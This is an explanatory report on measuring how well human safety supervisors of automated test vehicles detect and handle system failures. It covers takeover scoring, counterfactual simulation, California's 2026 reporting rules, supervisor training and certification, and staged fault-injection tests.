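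After a takeover, the operator can use a simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Google did this for 69 takeovers that it judged necessary for safety. Thirteen would have ended in a collision, according to Dixit and colleagues, and the other 56 involved problems such as misreading a traffic light or failing to yield to a pedestrian. The operator has to guess how other road users would have behaved, so the simulation is more reliable for a parked van than for a motorcyclist. The operator can then calculate latency from the takeovers in which the simulation confirms a hazardous failure, and report the number of precautionary takeovers separately.

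A supervisor who brakes early has kept that trip safe, even if the developers wanted to see what the software would do, so none of this is a reason to discourage caution. Rewarding short latencies encourages supervisors to take over before anything has gone wrong, and punishing unnecessary takeovers encourages them to wait too long. A supervisor who always takes over early may go for months without producing a usable latency, and the company will then have to stage a failure on a closed track to measure how quickly they respond.

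## Measuring whether interventions prevent harm

A supervisor who swerves within a second may still hit the motorcyclist in the next lane, so a company also has to measure whether interventions work. The **mitigation success rate** is the share of hazardous failures that the supervisor handled in time and correctly:

*mitigation success rate = failures handled in time and correctly ÷ all hazardous failures*

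The success rate is the share of hazardous failures that supervisors handle well. A company can count the takeovers its supervisors made, but it has no list of the ones they should have made. Suppose its logs show 50 takeovers after hazardous failures, and reviewers judge that the supervisors handled 48 of them well. The rate appears to be 96%. If the supervisors also failed to intervene in 10 other hazardous failures, the actual rate is 48 out of 60, or 80%. The disengagement log omits those 10 failures because the system was never disengaged.

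The company can search its recordings for missed interventions, but it won't know whether it has found them all. It can estimate the total with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose an automatic search finds 30 missed interventions. Human reviewers, working separately on the same recordings, find 20, including 12 that the search also found. The reviewers therefore caught 12 of the search's 30 events, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all missed interventions, the total is 50. The two lists contain 38 different events, so both methods missed about 12.

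The estimate assumes that events found by one method are no easier than average for the other to find. This is doubtful, because both methods will probably catch a violent near miss, and both may overlook a slow drift into an empty bike lane. The true total is therefore probably more than 50.

### The argument about disengagement counts

Disengagement counts leave out missed interventions, which is why *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* rejects them. The counts can also make poor supervision look like good software. Suppose two companies test identical software, which fails hazardously 100 times in each fleet. One company's supervisors take over 98 times and the other's 70 times. The second company reports fewer disengagements, so its software appears better, although its supervisors failed to intervene 30 times.

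California DMV dropped disengagement reports for a different reason. It concluded that they gave little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers, and stakeholders had argued that reporting all of these would be a burden. The replacement gives a cleaner count by leaving out harmless takeovers, but it still depends on a supervisor taking over, so it also leaves out failures that supervisors missed.

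Records of individual disengagements are still worth keeping, since each one marks a moment when somebody thought the car needed help. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo analysed each disengagement for potential collisions and near misses, then added it to a library of situations for testing later software. *DRARL* (2025) similarly uses 2,843 disengagements to find situations in which driving software needs more training.

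Even a count of takeovers has some use if a company has separate evidence about how often the software fails. Suppose a new version fails as often as the old one on a fixed set of simulated situations, but takeovers on the road fall by half. The simulated situations may not represent real driving, or supervisors may be intervening in a smaller share of failures, and the company should find out which.

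### What California requires in late 2026

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The requirements to report system failures, mileage and hard braking begin 120 days after the effective date. If the rules' effective date was the day of adoption, these requirements began on 26 August 2026.

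| Report | What it covers | What it can reveal about a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver in response to a malfunction or degradation | That the supervisor took over |
| Collisions | Crashes that a federal order requires companies to report to NHTSA | A missed intervention, if it ended in a crash |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking by the automated system on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Little, because the supervisor's own braking doesn't count |
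| Mileage | Miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode | Nothing alone, but it turns counts into rates |
| Police notices | Traffic violations that an officer alleges | A missed intervention, even without a crash |

The California DMV requires companies to report system failures monthly, with the time, coordinates and a plain-language account of the cause. They must report failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave out a takeover because its simulator predicts that nothing would have happened. The department can also ask for sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before the event.

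Hard braking means the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. For each event, the company must state what object the system was braking for, or that it recognised none. This should help expose software that brakes for nothing, but it won't expose software that fails to brake, as in the van example.

None of these reports shows how often a test driver failed to act. Police notices come closest. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a car in autonomous mode run a red light has been able to issue a notice, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours. Notices issued when a supervisor was on board document failures that the supervisor did not prevent, but only those that an officer saw.

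The definition of a system failure is also open to interpretation. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines it as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", and includes degraded performance. If a car misjudges one gap in traffic while all its components work as designed, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and might not report the supervisor's takeover. A company that wants to evaluate its supervisors needs a broader internal record than the one California requires.

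### Searching the logs

To find missed interventions, a company has to search all of its cars' automated driving, including the stretches without a takeover. Traffic violations are a good place to start. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* suggests counting cases in which the car runs a stop sign, enters a bike lane without good reason, or fails to yield to a pedestrian who then has to back off.

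Software can find many of these by comparing the car's path with a map. For stop signs, it can flag every crossing of a stop line at which the car's speed never fell below, say, 1 mph. This includes cases where the car rolls through an empty junction, which a near-miss search would not find because no other road user is close enough. It won't flag a car that ignores a temporary sign missing from the map.

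Identifying near misses requires thresholds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies simulated encounters by the lowest value of a variant of time to collision. An encounter is a near-crash if that value is above zero and up to half a second, high-risk if it is up to one second, and a minor conflict if it is up to two seconds.

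Wang and Zhou used several signals to pick out takeovers for manual review, which helps because one signal can miss what another catches. Their rules flagged a takeover if, in the seconds afterwards:

- time to collision fell below 2 seconds, or dropped unusually fast,
- the car braked at more than 5 metres per second squared,
- its acceleration changed unusually abruptly, or
- its combined braking, accelerating and cornering exceeded half the force of gravity.

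An operator could run similar rules over all its automated driving. It should prefer fixed limits to the two "unusual" ones, which Wang and Zhou set to select roughly the most extreme 2% of cases. A rule like that flags about 2% of cases each month, however safe the driving was, so it can help the operator choose which cases to review but can't show whether safety is improving.

Another weakness of time to collision is that it's low only when two road users are on course to collide, so it doesn't detect a car passing a cyclist at 40 mph with a foot to spare. The company needs a separate clearance rule that depends on speed. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* gives the example of a three-foot minimum, which might reasonably shrink to two feet when the car is moving slowly through dense traffic.

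These searches also depend on what the car detected. Wang and Zhou could apply the two-second rule to only 3,662 of their 5,781 takeovers, because the others lacked a usable signal. Running more thorough detection software over the recordings later helps here, as it does when comparing gaze with traffic. The company can also search for signs that other people reacted, such as a horn on the cabin microphone or a following car that brakes hard.

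### Watching without knowing what happened next

Reviewers must then decide whether each flagged event called for a takeover. Someone who has just watched a car stop inches from a van will probably say that the supervisor should have braked earlier. To reduce this hindsight bias, the company can cut the clip before the outcome and ask reviewers whether they would take over at that point. It can then show different reviewers longer versions, each ending half a second later than the last, to find when most of them would take over.

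Reviewers who know that something may be about to happen are more suspicious than a supervisor in the fifth hour of a shift. The company should therefore mix clips of uneventful driving in with the flagged ones. If reviewers want to take over in a tenth of the uneventful clips, their judgement on the flagged clips is too cautious to use without adjustment.

A supervisor's own account is useful but can't establish whether an intervention prevented harm. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with Tesla users who often took over out of discomfort or distrust and couldn't tell whether they had needed to. One described an impending head-on collision and thought the car would probably have corrected itself, but had not been willing to find out. Professional supervisors also can't be sure what the vehicle would have done if they hadn't intervened.

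### Simulating what the car would have done

A counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo's method, published by Schwall and colleagues in 2020, is a clear example. They illustrate it with a car that slows for a pedestrian. The speeds and distances here were invented for this report.

A test car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 30 mph, with another car 13 metres behind it. The test car detects a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing and begins to slow. The supervisor sees that the pedestrian isn't trying to cross, takes over and keeps the original speed. No collision occurs, and the company wants to know whether the takeover prevented one with the car behind.

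The simulator first gives the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and lets it keep driving. For example, the software might brake at 4 metres per second squared for two seconds and then continue at 5 metres per second.

Next, the simulator compares this path with the recorded path of the car behind. That car never slowed, because the supervisor kept the test car moving. In the simulation, the car behind hits the back of the test car after 2.6 seconds. But this collision is unrealistic, because a real driver would have seen the brake lights.

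The simulator therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how drivers respond when a car ahead brakes. Suppose the modelled driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared after some delay:

| Following driver brakes after | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | No contact, 7.7 m to spare |
| 1.5 s | No contact, 3.7 m to spare |
| 2.0 s | Contact at about 4 mph |
| 2.5 s | Contact at about 16 mph |

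The assessment of the supervisor's takeover depends on the reaction time assumed for the following driver. The takeover was unnecessary if that driver would have braked within 1.5 seconds, and it prevented a collision if they would have taken 2 seconds or more.

The outcome also depends on how the software would have braked. If the car had slowed only to 9 metres per second, the following driver could have waited more than three seconds without hitting it. Waymo ran these simulations with the software version the car was running that day, because newer versions already incorporated lessons from the same disengagements. Using that version is also fair when judging supervisors, since they have to respond to the software in the car.

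For simplicity, the published results use models that give one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities to several outcomes could improve on this. If one in ten drivers would take at least two seconds to brake, the takeover in the example prevents a tenth of a collision on average. Adding these fractions over many takeovers gives an expected number of collisions prevented, which doesn't depend on a single guess about how another driver would respond.

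Sometimes it is sensible to assume that the other driver won't react at all. One of Waymo's operators took over late at night when a car was coming the wrong way down the lane. In the simulation, Waymo's car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have kept going. If they had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might have shown no collision.

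The paper covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator at the wheel, plus a small amount of driverless operation. In 27 cases, simulation predicted a contact if the operator had not taken over. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or more than one every 230 miles. Almost all the events in a count of disengagements would therefore be ones where the simulator predicted no contact even without the takeover.

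These figures don't give a reliable mitigation success rate. Waymo's cars had 19 real contacts with an operator on board, and operators apparently prevented another 27, which gives a rate of 59% (27 of 46). But in at least 13 of the 19 real contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, often while it was stopped, and a supervisor can do little to prevent that. The rate also leaves out dangerous failures that didn't end in contact. A company has to decide whether a supervisor could have prevented an event before counting it as a miss.

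Waymo has since reported real outcomes from driving with nobody at the wheel. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, examined one million miles of this driving and found no reported injuries. This approach avoids simulating what the software would have done without a person, but it provides no supervisor to evaluate.

Newer simulation research uses driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop after a given action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving records only one outcome per episode, so predictions of what would have happened otherwise can't be checked against it. Its benchmark runs the same scene several times in the CARLA simulator. One run follows the original action, another changes how the car moves along its path, and a third leaves out the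 event, such as a car pulling out of a side street.

When the benchmark changes the car's movement, the rest of the scene replays unchanged. A model could therefore score well and still be wrong about how the driver behind the car in the example would react, and that reaction determines whether the takeover was necessary.

### Scoring each intervention

With the recordings and simulations in hand, two reviewers can independently assign each event to one of six categories:

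| Score | What happened | Effect on the supervisor's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The supervisor handled a hazardous failure in time and correctly | Success |
| Unnecessary | The system would have handled the situation safely | Left out |
| Late | The supervisor acted with too little time or distance to spare | Miss |
| Wrong | The supervisor acted in time but chose a dangerous response | Miss |
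| Absent | The supervisor didn't respond to a hazardous failure | Miss |
| Override failure | The supervisor acted properly but the vehicle didn't yield control | Left out, but a miss for the test as a whole |

Suppose a company scores 120 takeovers. It judges 36 necessary, 78 unnecessary, 3 late and 2 wrong, and finds one override failure. It also searches the recordings and finds another 9 failures to which nobody responded. The supervisors' success rate is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Including the override failure, the success rate for people and vehicles together is 36 out of 51, or 71%. If none of these events ended in a crash, the log alone would show 120 disengagements and no harm.

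Reviewers should judge a response by what the supervisor knew at the time. If a supervisor swerves into the next lane without checking it, reviewers should score the response "wrong" even if the lane happens to be empty. The cabin video may show whether the supervisor looked at the mirror, but it can't prove that they had no other way of knowing the lane was clear. For late responses, the company should set the required margin in advance, so that reviewers can't decide afterward that stopping a few inches from a van was a success.

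Unnecessary takeovers are the hardest to identify. *DRARL* tests a program that tries to separate "casual" takeovers from those caused by a fault in the driving software. The test uses 2,400 frames of normal driving as stand-ins for casual takeovers. This probably makes the test too easy, because supervisors rarely take over at random moments in ordinary traffic. A real precautionary takeover usually follows something that looked wrong.

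When reviewers can't agree, they should mark the event as unclear. The company can then report how far the success rate falls if all the unclear cases are counted as misses. If it drops from 95% to 60%, the company doesn't yet know how good its supervisors are.

Override failures should be extremely rare, but the company needs to record every one. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* argues that the means of switching off the system must work every time, and recommends designing it to ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. If the supervisor was also late, the reviewers should record both problems, since fixing the switch won't make the supervisor faster.

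### The Tucson truck crash

On 6 April 2022, an automated truck belonging to the developer TuSimple turned sharply left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, crossed a lane of traffic and struck a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the truck followed a computer-generated command that was several minutes old, and that the safety driver tried to countersteer.

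TuSimple described the cause as human error. According to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*, the company said two operators had re-engaged the automated mode without completing all the steps needed to do so safely. In its report to NHTSA, cited by Heavy Duty Trucking, the company said the driver and test engineer had tried to engage a system that wasn't functional at the time. TuSimple (2023) later announced that the federal truck safety agency had closed its investigation without penalties.

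The two operators had just tried to switch the system on and the driver tried to steer back, so inattention probably doesn't explain the crash, and "absent" is the wrong score. Choosing between the other categories requires the steering log. If the driver began to countersteer after the last moment when it could have worked, the response was late. If the driver acted in time and the truck kept turning left, the override failed. If the driver steered too weakly or in the wrong direction, the response was wrong.

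Even a late response might not reflect badly on the driver. As a rough example, suppose the truck was 5 metres from the barrier when it began to accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared. If countersteering could slow the sideways movement at the same rate, the driver had to be countersteering fully within about 1.6 seconds to avoid the barrier. The driver would need some of that time to notice the movement and turn the wheel. The company should record the time available beside the score, because a driver who needs 1.8 seconds for such a failure may be as good as anyone it could hire.

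The scoring scheme covers the response to the failure but not the mistake that preceded it. According to TuSimple, the operators made an error when they re-engaged the system. But the truck also let them engage a system that wasn't ready, and then carried out an old command at highway speed. A company that records only "human error" may retrain its operators and leave the truck able to do the same thing again. Reviewers should score the re-engagement separately from the attempt to recover, and record the software's role in both.

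Safety metrics usually focus on the driving system. In a thesis on automated trucks at the University of California, Los Angeles, Cosmin-Spanoche points out that a fleet may also involve a safety driver on board, a fleet operations centre and sometimes a second person in the cab. She proposes deriving metrics from a model of how all these parts interact, including the effects of hardware, software and people on safety.

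Applying this approach to the Tucson crash, a company could measure how often crews try to engage a system that isn't ready, and how often the software refuses. If crews try once a week and the software always refuses, the company has a training problem. If the software sometimes accepts, the company should stop testing until it fixes the software, because it may not get another warning before a crash.

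### How many failures a company needs

Suppose a company examines *n* hazardous failures and finds that its supervisors missed none of them. The true probability of a miss, *p*, could still be above zero, because even a mediocre supervisor will sometimes have a clean record. If the failures are independent, the chance of a clean record is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

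*upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

To show that supervisors miss fewer than 1% of failures, a company needs about 300 failures without a miss. That takes 300,000 miles of testing if the vehicle fails once every 1,000 miles, and 15 million if it fails once every 50,000.

One miss raises the upper bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the company needs about 470 failures to keep it under 1%. With two misses, it needs about 630.

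The calculation also assumes that the company would have found any misses. If its search catches only half of them, finding none gives an upper bound twice as high, 6 ÷ *n*. The company then needs 600 failures, or 30 million miles at the lower failure rate. Improving the search from 50% to 100% would help as much as doubling the fleet for the whole period.

A single supervisor would take too long to encounter 300 failures. Someone who works 250 shifts a year and covers 100 miles a shift travels 25,000 miles a year. At that pace, reaching 300 failures would take about 12 years if the vehicle fails once per 1,000 miles, and about 600 years if it fails once per 50,000 miles.

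Ranking supervisors by a year's results doesn't work either. Suppose one supervisor misses 2% of failures and another misses 6%. Over 25 failures, the better one has a 40% chance of missing at least one, and the worse one has a 21% chance of missing none. A company that dismissed everyone with a miss would lose many of its better supervisors and keep some of its worst. It has to judge individuals mainly on things it can observe more often, such as their attention, their response times and how they handle staged failures. It should still investigate every miss, because the recording may show a cause it can fix.

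Pooling results across supervisors makes the numbers more manageable, since 30 supervisors with 10 failures each give the company its 300. But the result is a group average, which can hide a dangerous supervisor. If 29 supervisors never miss a failure and the thirtieth misses one in five, the average miss rate is about 0.7%. There is also an 11% chance that the thirtieth supervisor catches all 10 failures, which would give the whole group a clean record.

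The failures must also be independent, and in testing they often aren't. If the software makes the same mistake at the same junction every morning, supervisors soon learn to expect it. Two hundred successful takeovers there show that supervisors can handle a failure they expect, but provide almost no evidence of how they would handle an unexpected one. The company should group repeated failures and count each group once, which may leave it with far fewer than 300.

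Pooling failures over time has a similar problem. A company can reach 300 sooner by including failures from earlier software, but that software failed more often, so the supervisors were probably more alert. If the company uses only the current version, and it fails once per 50,000 miles, the company has to drive 15 million miles without changing the software in any way that affects how the supervisors behave. If it finds a dangerous fault during those miles, it will want to fix it and will then have to start counting again.

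## What training records, certification and staged tests show

If a company has seen too few real failures to judge a supervisor, it can stage some on a closed track or check the supervisor's training records, which are available before the supervisor faces a real failure. The usefulness of a training record depends on whether it shows attendance, knowledge, skill or sustained performance. A supervisor may have attended a class without learning the material, learned it without being able to apply it, or lost the skill since.

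### The consortium's five stages

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2019 best practice, which is voluntary, divides a supervisor's training into five stages.

| Stage | What the company can file | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Licence, driving and criminal records, drug test, driving assessment, interview notes | Past conduct and basic driving skill |
| Basic driving | Written exam and manual driving test | Knowledge and driving skill |
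| Automated system | Written exam and closed-course assessment | Knowledge, and skill at supervising on that day |
| First public driving | An experienced colleague's observations | Skill in real traffic while someone watches |
| Re-evaluation | Repeated exams, driving tests and refresher courses | Whether knowledge and skill have lasted |

**Selection.** Candidates need at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violation in the previous three years. The company also interviews them to assess their "safety mindset". The consortium wants people who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it, and who expect the vehicle to fail. This attitude may be the most important selection criterion, but interviews measure it poorly because anyone who wants the job can claim to expect failures.

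**Basic driving.** Trainees study stopping distances, practise evasive manoeuvres and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. They then drive manually in the kind of traffic where the company will test. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before going further. A good result suggests they will respond correctly once they notice a failure, but it's no evidence that they will notice one.

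In the classroom, trainee supervisors learn what each sensor does well and badly, and how to tell whether the automated system is on. On the closed course, they first watch the car deal with scripted scenes whose outcome the instructors know. The instructors then introduce situations the system can't handle, and trainees have to intervene. Trainees must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise on public roads.

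This assessment comes closest to the real job, but the consortium doesn't set a number of faults, a pass mark or a minimum time without events. A company could follow the best practice whether it announced two faults in advance or introduced twenty without warning.

When public driving begins, the trainee may first ride as the second person in the car, then supervise it while experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex traffic. An observer in the next seat probably keeps the trainee alert. The car may also make no dangerous mistakes during those days, in which case a record of "no problems" is little evidence that the trainee can handle them. The file should therefore state how many failures the trainee faced.

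The consortium wants companies to re-evaluate supervisors by giving them further written tests on the current hardware and software and having them show again that they can drive well. It also wants refresher courses that include staged faults, and retraining after an infraction or a long absence. It doesn't say how often any of this should happen. Because it lists staged faults under refresher training rather than among the skills to re-evaluate, a company could record that a supervisor attended the exercise without recording how many faults they caught.

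The consortium also recommends reviewing the course at least once a year, including its effects on trainees' behaviour and on outcomes. To do this, a company has to compare training results with what supervisors later do on the road, as it can with attention scores.

### What SAE took over

In December 2020, SAE International rewrote its guidance, J3018, to include material from the best practice. The new edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers Levels 3 to 5 and applies only to supervisors inside the vehicle. The consortium had left out Level 3. SAE also changed the document from an information report to a recommended practice. The consortium had already taken its definition of a fallback test driver from J3018's 2019 edition.

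SAE International wants companies to pair novices with experienced testers, and wants managers to explain any update that affects how the vehicle performs. It also says engineers should adjust the software during a drive only after a qualified person has judged that the change doesn't create an unacceptable risk. Otherwise, a supervisor whose training was up to date at the start of a trip could end up supervising software that nobody has explained to them.

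### A certificate for individual supervisors

Carmakers have long certified their own test drivers, but they don't always recognise each other's certificates. *Standardized professional driver certification a reality thanks in part to ATC engineer* (Roelker, 2020) describes how SAE set out to solve this with a common certificate, J3300. The exam covers skills such as cornering, accelerating and braking, at four levels of expertise. Examiners assess safety, control, consistency, pace, and behaviour and attitude.

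On 20 July 2026, SAE International added a certificate for safety supervisors, J3300/3, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*. It is an endorsement on top of the basic J3300 certificate. Examiners certified under J3300 conduct the test, and an independent administrator, Probitas Authentication, keeps the records. Drivers can use the endorsement to demonstrate their skills, and test facilities can look for it when hiring.

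Bernie Duplan, a US Army engineer who helped write J3300, told Roelker in 2020 that understanding your own mental state and staying focused are critical when the vehicle does most of the driving. The planned endorsement would cover these cognitive processes as well as driving skill. AutoConnectedCar's *Pro Driver Standards from SAE* (2020) reports that all certificates in the family would have objective pass/fail criteria.

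SAE's public description of J3300/3 doesn't state the test tasks, the pass mark or how long the endorsement lasts. A company should find these out before it relies on the certificate. The description also cites no evidence that certified supervisors miss fewer failures than uncertified ones. A company could check this by putting both groups through the same staged test.

Even a very good general examination can't cover the particular ways one company's software fails. Focus is also hard to test this way, because candidates have every reason to concentrate during an exam.

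### Training law in California and the United Kingdom

California requires companies to train their supervisors and prescribes part of the course. The United Kingdom leaves the course to the company.

| | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Permits for the company and each test driver | No permit for ordinary trials |
| Driving history | Three years with a valid licence, at most one violation point, ten years without a drink- or drug-driving conviction | The right class of licence on public roads; several years' experience recommended |
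| Training | Compulsory, with some required content | Expected, with content left to the company |
| Who judges competence | The company | The company |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the rules the state adopted in April 2026. The supervisors' training course must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the supervisor's experience to the technical maturity of the system. A company that materially changes its course must send the department the new outline within ten business days. The version in force in March 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, did not require this notice.

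The company certifies that each test driver is competent and reports the date they completed the course. That date shows only that the driver attended, and the operator in the 2018 Tempe crash had also completed her employer's course. The rules don't require an exam or set a refresher interval for people in the driver's seat. They are stricter for remote drivers, whom the company must assess and certify for each type of task.

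In the United Kingdom, a trial is legal if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and has a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take control. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* confirms that companies need no permit or approval. Most other expectations for trials are guidance in the UK government's *Code of Practice*. A court may consider a company's failure to follow the code, but following it doesn't guarantee immunity from liability.

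Under the code's November 2023 edition, companies should make sure supervisors are competent and keep training them. The code describes the handover between automated and manual driving as particularly important to practise. It also recommends that companies consider how to measure supervisors' performance, which California's training rule doesn't mention. The government revised the code in June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). A company planning a trial now should use the revised wording.

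Neither California's rules nor the 2023 code specifies how many staged failures a supervisor must catch. A company that doesn't run its own tests can comply with both without knowing whether its supervisors would notice a silent failure.

### Ways to stage a failure

In the simplest staged test, an instructor tells the trainee that the car won't brake for the next obstacle, and the trainee takes over. This is a sensible way to teach the manoeuvre, and it shows that the trainee can carry it out. To find out whether a supervisor can notice a failure, the company has to keep the timing secret.

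On a closed track, engineers can do this with **fault injection**, deliberately making part of the system fail. For example, a program can delete a foam van from the list of objects the car has detected, so the car carries on as if the lane were clear. Engineers can also hold back a braking command or add a small steering error. They can limit the size of the error and fit an independent brake that stops the car if the supervisor doesn't.

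Simulators are better for failures that would be dangerous even on a track. They also make it easy to run hours of uneventful driving and to give every supervisor the same failure. However, they don't fully reproduce the feel of a moving vehicle, and supervisors know that nobody can get hurt. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium accepts simulators for training but not as a replacement for experience in a real vehicle. A company can check its simulator by putting the same supervisors through similar failures in the simulator and on a track. If the people who respond late in the simulator also respond late on the track, the company can use the simulator for more of its testing.

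### A worked test

The numbers in this design are invented. A candidate supervises a test car on a closed loop for ten shifts, each with four hours of watching and the company's usual breaks. Every six minutes the car meets one of four kinds of situation, for a total of 400 encounters. It handles 380 correctly and mishandles 20, five of each kind.

| Situation | Staged fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
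| Foam van in the lane | The car doesn't brake | Brake |
| Dummy pedestrian at a crossing | The car doesn't give way | Brake |
| Bend | The car steers wide | Steer back and slow down |
| Foam car in the next lane | The car starts to move into it | Steer back into the lane |

The 380 encounters that the car handled correctly matter as much as the faults. If the van appeared only when the car was about to fail, supervisors could predict the fault from seeing the van.

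The ten shifts contain 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 faults, in random order. In five of them, the first fault comes in the fourth hour. The time without a fault ranges from six minutes to nearly four hours. Because two shifts have no faults, candidates can't assume that a fault must be due as a quiet shift nears its end.

The test is blinded. A program schedules the faults, and the candidate doesn't know the schedule. Nor does anyone else in the car, because a colleague who knew might tense up or stop talking just before a fault. A controller beside the track can see the schedule and stop the test. The people who score the recordings don't know how the candidate did in earlier tests.

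To pass, the candidate must respond correctly to at least 19 of the 20 faults, with at least 0.3 seconds to spare each time. They must also take over in no more than 19 of the 380 encounters that the car would have handled. Without the second limit, a candidate could pass by braking in every encounter.

If every fault is equally hard and the results are independent, the chance of catching at least 19 faults depends on the candidate's true miss rate as follows:

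| Share of faults the candidate misses in the long run | Chance of catching at least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 94% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 7% |

The test rejects most very poor supervisors, but about 40% of those who miss 10% of faults would still pass. Raising the pass mark to 20 out of 20 would cut that to about 12%, but it would also fail a third of the candidates who miss only 2%. Telling these two groups apart more reliably requires staging more faults, which takes more time on the track.

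Ten track shifts per supervisor is already expensive, but the company could spread them over a year, roughly one a month, so that they also serve as refresher training. It could then pool the results to see whether supervisors miss more faults after long waits. Thirty supervisors would face 150 faults after more than three hours without one, and 450 after shorter waits. If they missed 12 (8%) after the long waits and 9 (2%) after the shorter ones, the company would have good reason to shorten its shifts or rotate supervisors more often.

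### Why expecting a fault helps

In the van example, suppose the car starts braking slightly late in 5% of the encounters it handles safely. A supervisor who sees it pass its usual braking point has to decide whether it has failed or is only late.

If *f* is the share of encounters in which the car fails, the chance that this is a real failure is

*f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × 0.05)*

| Setting | Share of encounters with a failure | Chance that this is one |
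|---|---|---|
| Short exam with many faults | 1 in 2 | 95% |
| The worked test | 1 in 20 | 51% |
| Road test with good software | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

In the short exam, a candidate who sees the car pass its usual braking point can be almost certain that it has failed, and will brake at once. In the fourth hour of an uneventful shift, the same person knows from dozens of earlier cases that the car nearly always brakes a moment later. The supervisor can therefore respond later than they did in the exam without being tired or distracted, although the vigilance decrement adds to the delay.

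Waiting to see whether the car will brake is the wrong choice on the road, because a 2% chance of hitting a van is far too high when the alternative is an unnecessary stop. A company can therefore teach a fixed rule, such as braking whenever the car passes its usual braking point, so that the supervisor doesn't have to judge how likely a failure is. The company then needs a test with rare faults to check whether supervisors follow the rule after the car has braked correctly many times in a row.

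The worked test only partly achieves this, since its faults are 50 times as common as those on the road. At the road rate of one failure per 1,000 encounters, with 40 encounters a shift, the test would take 500 shifts to produce 20 faults, and no company could do that for each supervisor. A good result in a staged test is therefore closer to an upper limit on how well someone will do on the road than to a prediction.

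### Faults on public roads

Planting faults during ordinary road tests would solve this problem, because supervisors would be on a normal shift in real traffic, with no more reason than usual to expect a failure. But the consortium says companies should never conduct fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

Its position is easy to defend, because planting faults can cause crashes even when there is a backup system. Suppose a company plants 1,000 dangerous faults and its supervisors miss 2% of them, leaving 20 for the backup to handle. If the backup fails once in those 20 times, the company has caused a crash, possibly involving someone who never agreed to take part. The backup also can't protect people from the supervisor's reaction. A supervisor who catches the fault may brake hard and be hit from behind, or swerve and hit a cyclist.

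If a company's backup is far more reliable than that, the company should leave it on during all its testing, where it would prevent real crashes. Planted faults would also be hard to reconcile with California's requirement that a company reasonably determine its vehicles are safe to operate before testing them on public roads.

A company can learn some things about its supervisors without staging a fault. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams, using a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a person plays the part of the automation. The assessors thought aloud while they supervised the system and when it prompted them to take over. A company could have its supervisors think aloud in the same way to learn whether they know what the car should do next.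 But this can't replace surprise faults on a track, because talking probably helps people stay alert and the prompts don't test whether supervisors would take over without one.

### When an update makes training out of date

A software update can make a supervisor's training out of date without making the car drive any worse. In the van example, the car normally starts to slow at 40 metres. If it doesn't, the supervisor has two seconds to brake. Suppose an update makes the car start slowing at 30 metres and brake slightly harder. It still stops comfortably, but if it fails to brake, the supervisor has only about 1.3 seconds.

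A supervisor who takes 1.6 seconds to respond passed the old test with time to spare but would now be too late. Someone who hasn't heard about the change may learn within a few days to wait longer, but without a clear idea of how long.

A supervisor who attends a pre-trip briefing on the change may not have absorbed it, and reading that the car now brakes later won't immediately change a habit built up over months. A quick check is to show the supervisor a video from the updated car and ask them to press a button when it should start slowing. If they press at 40 metres, they still expect the old behaviour.

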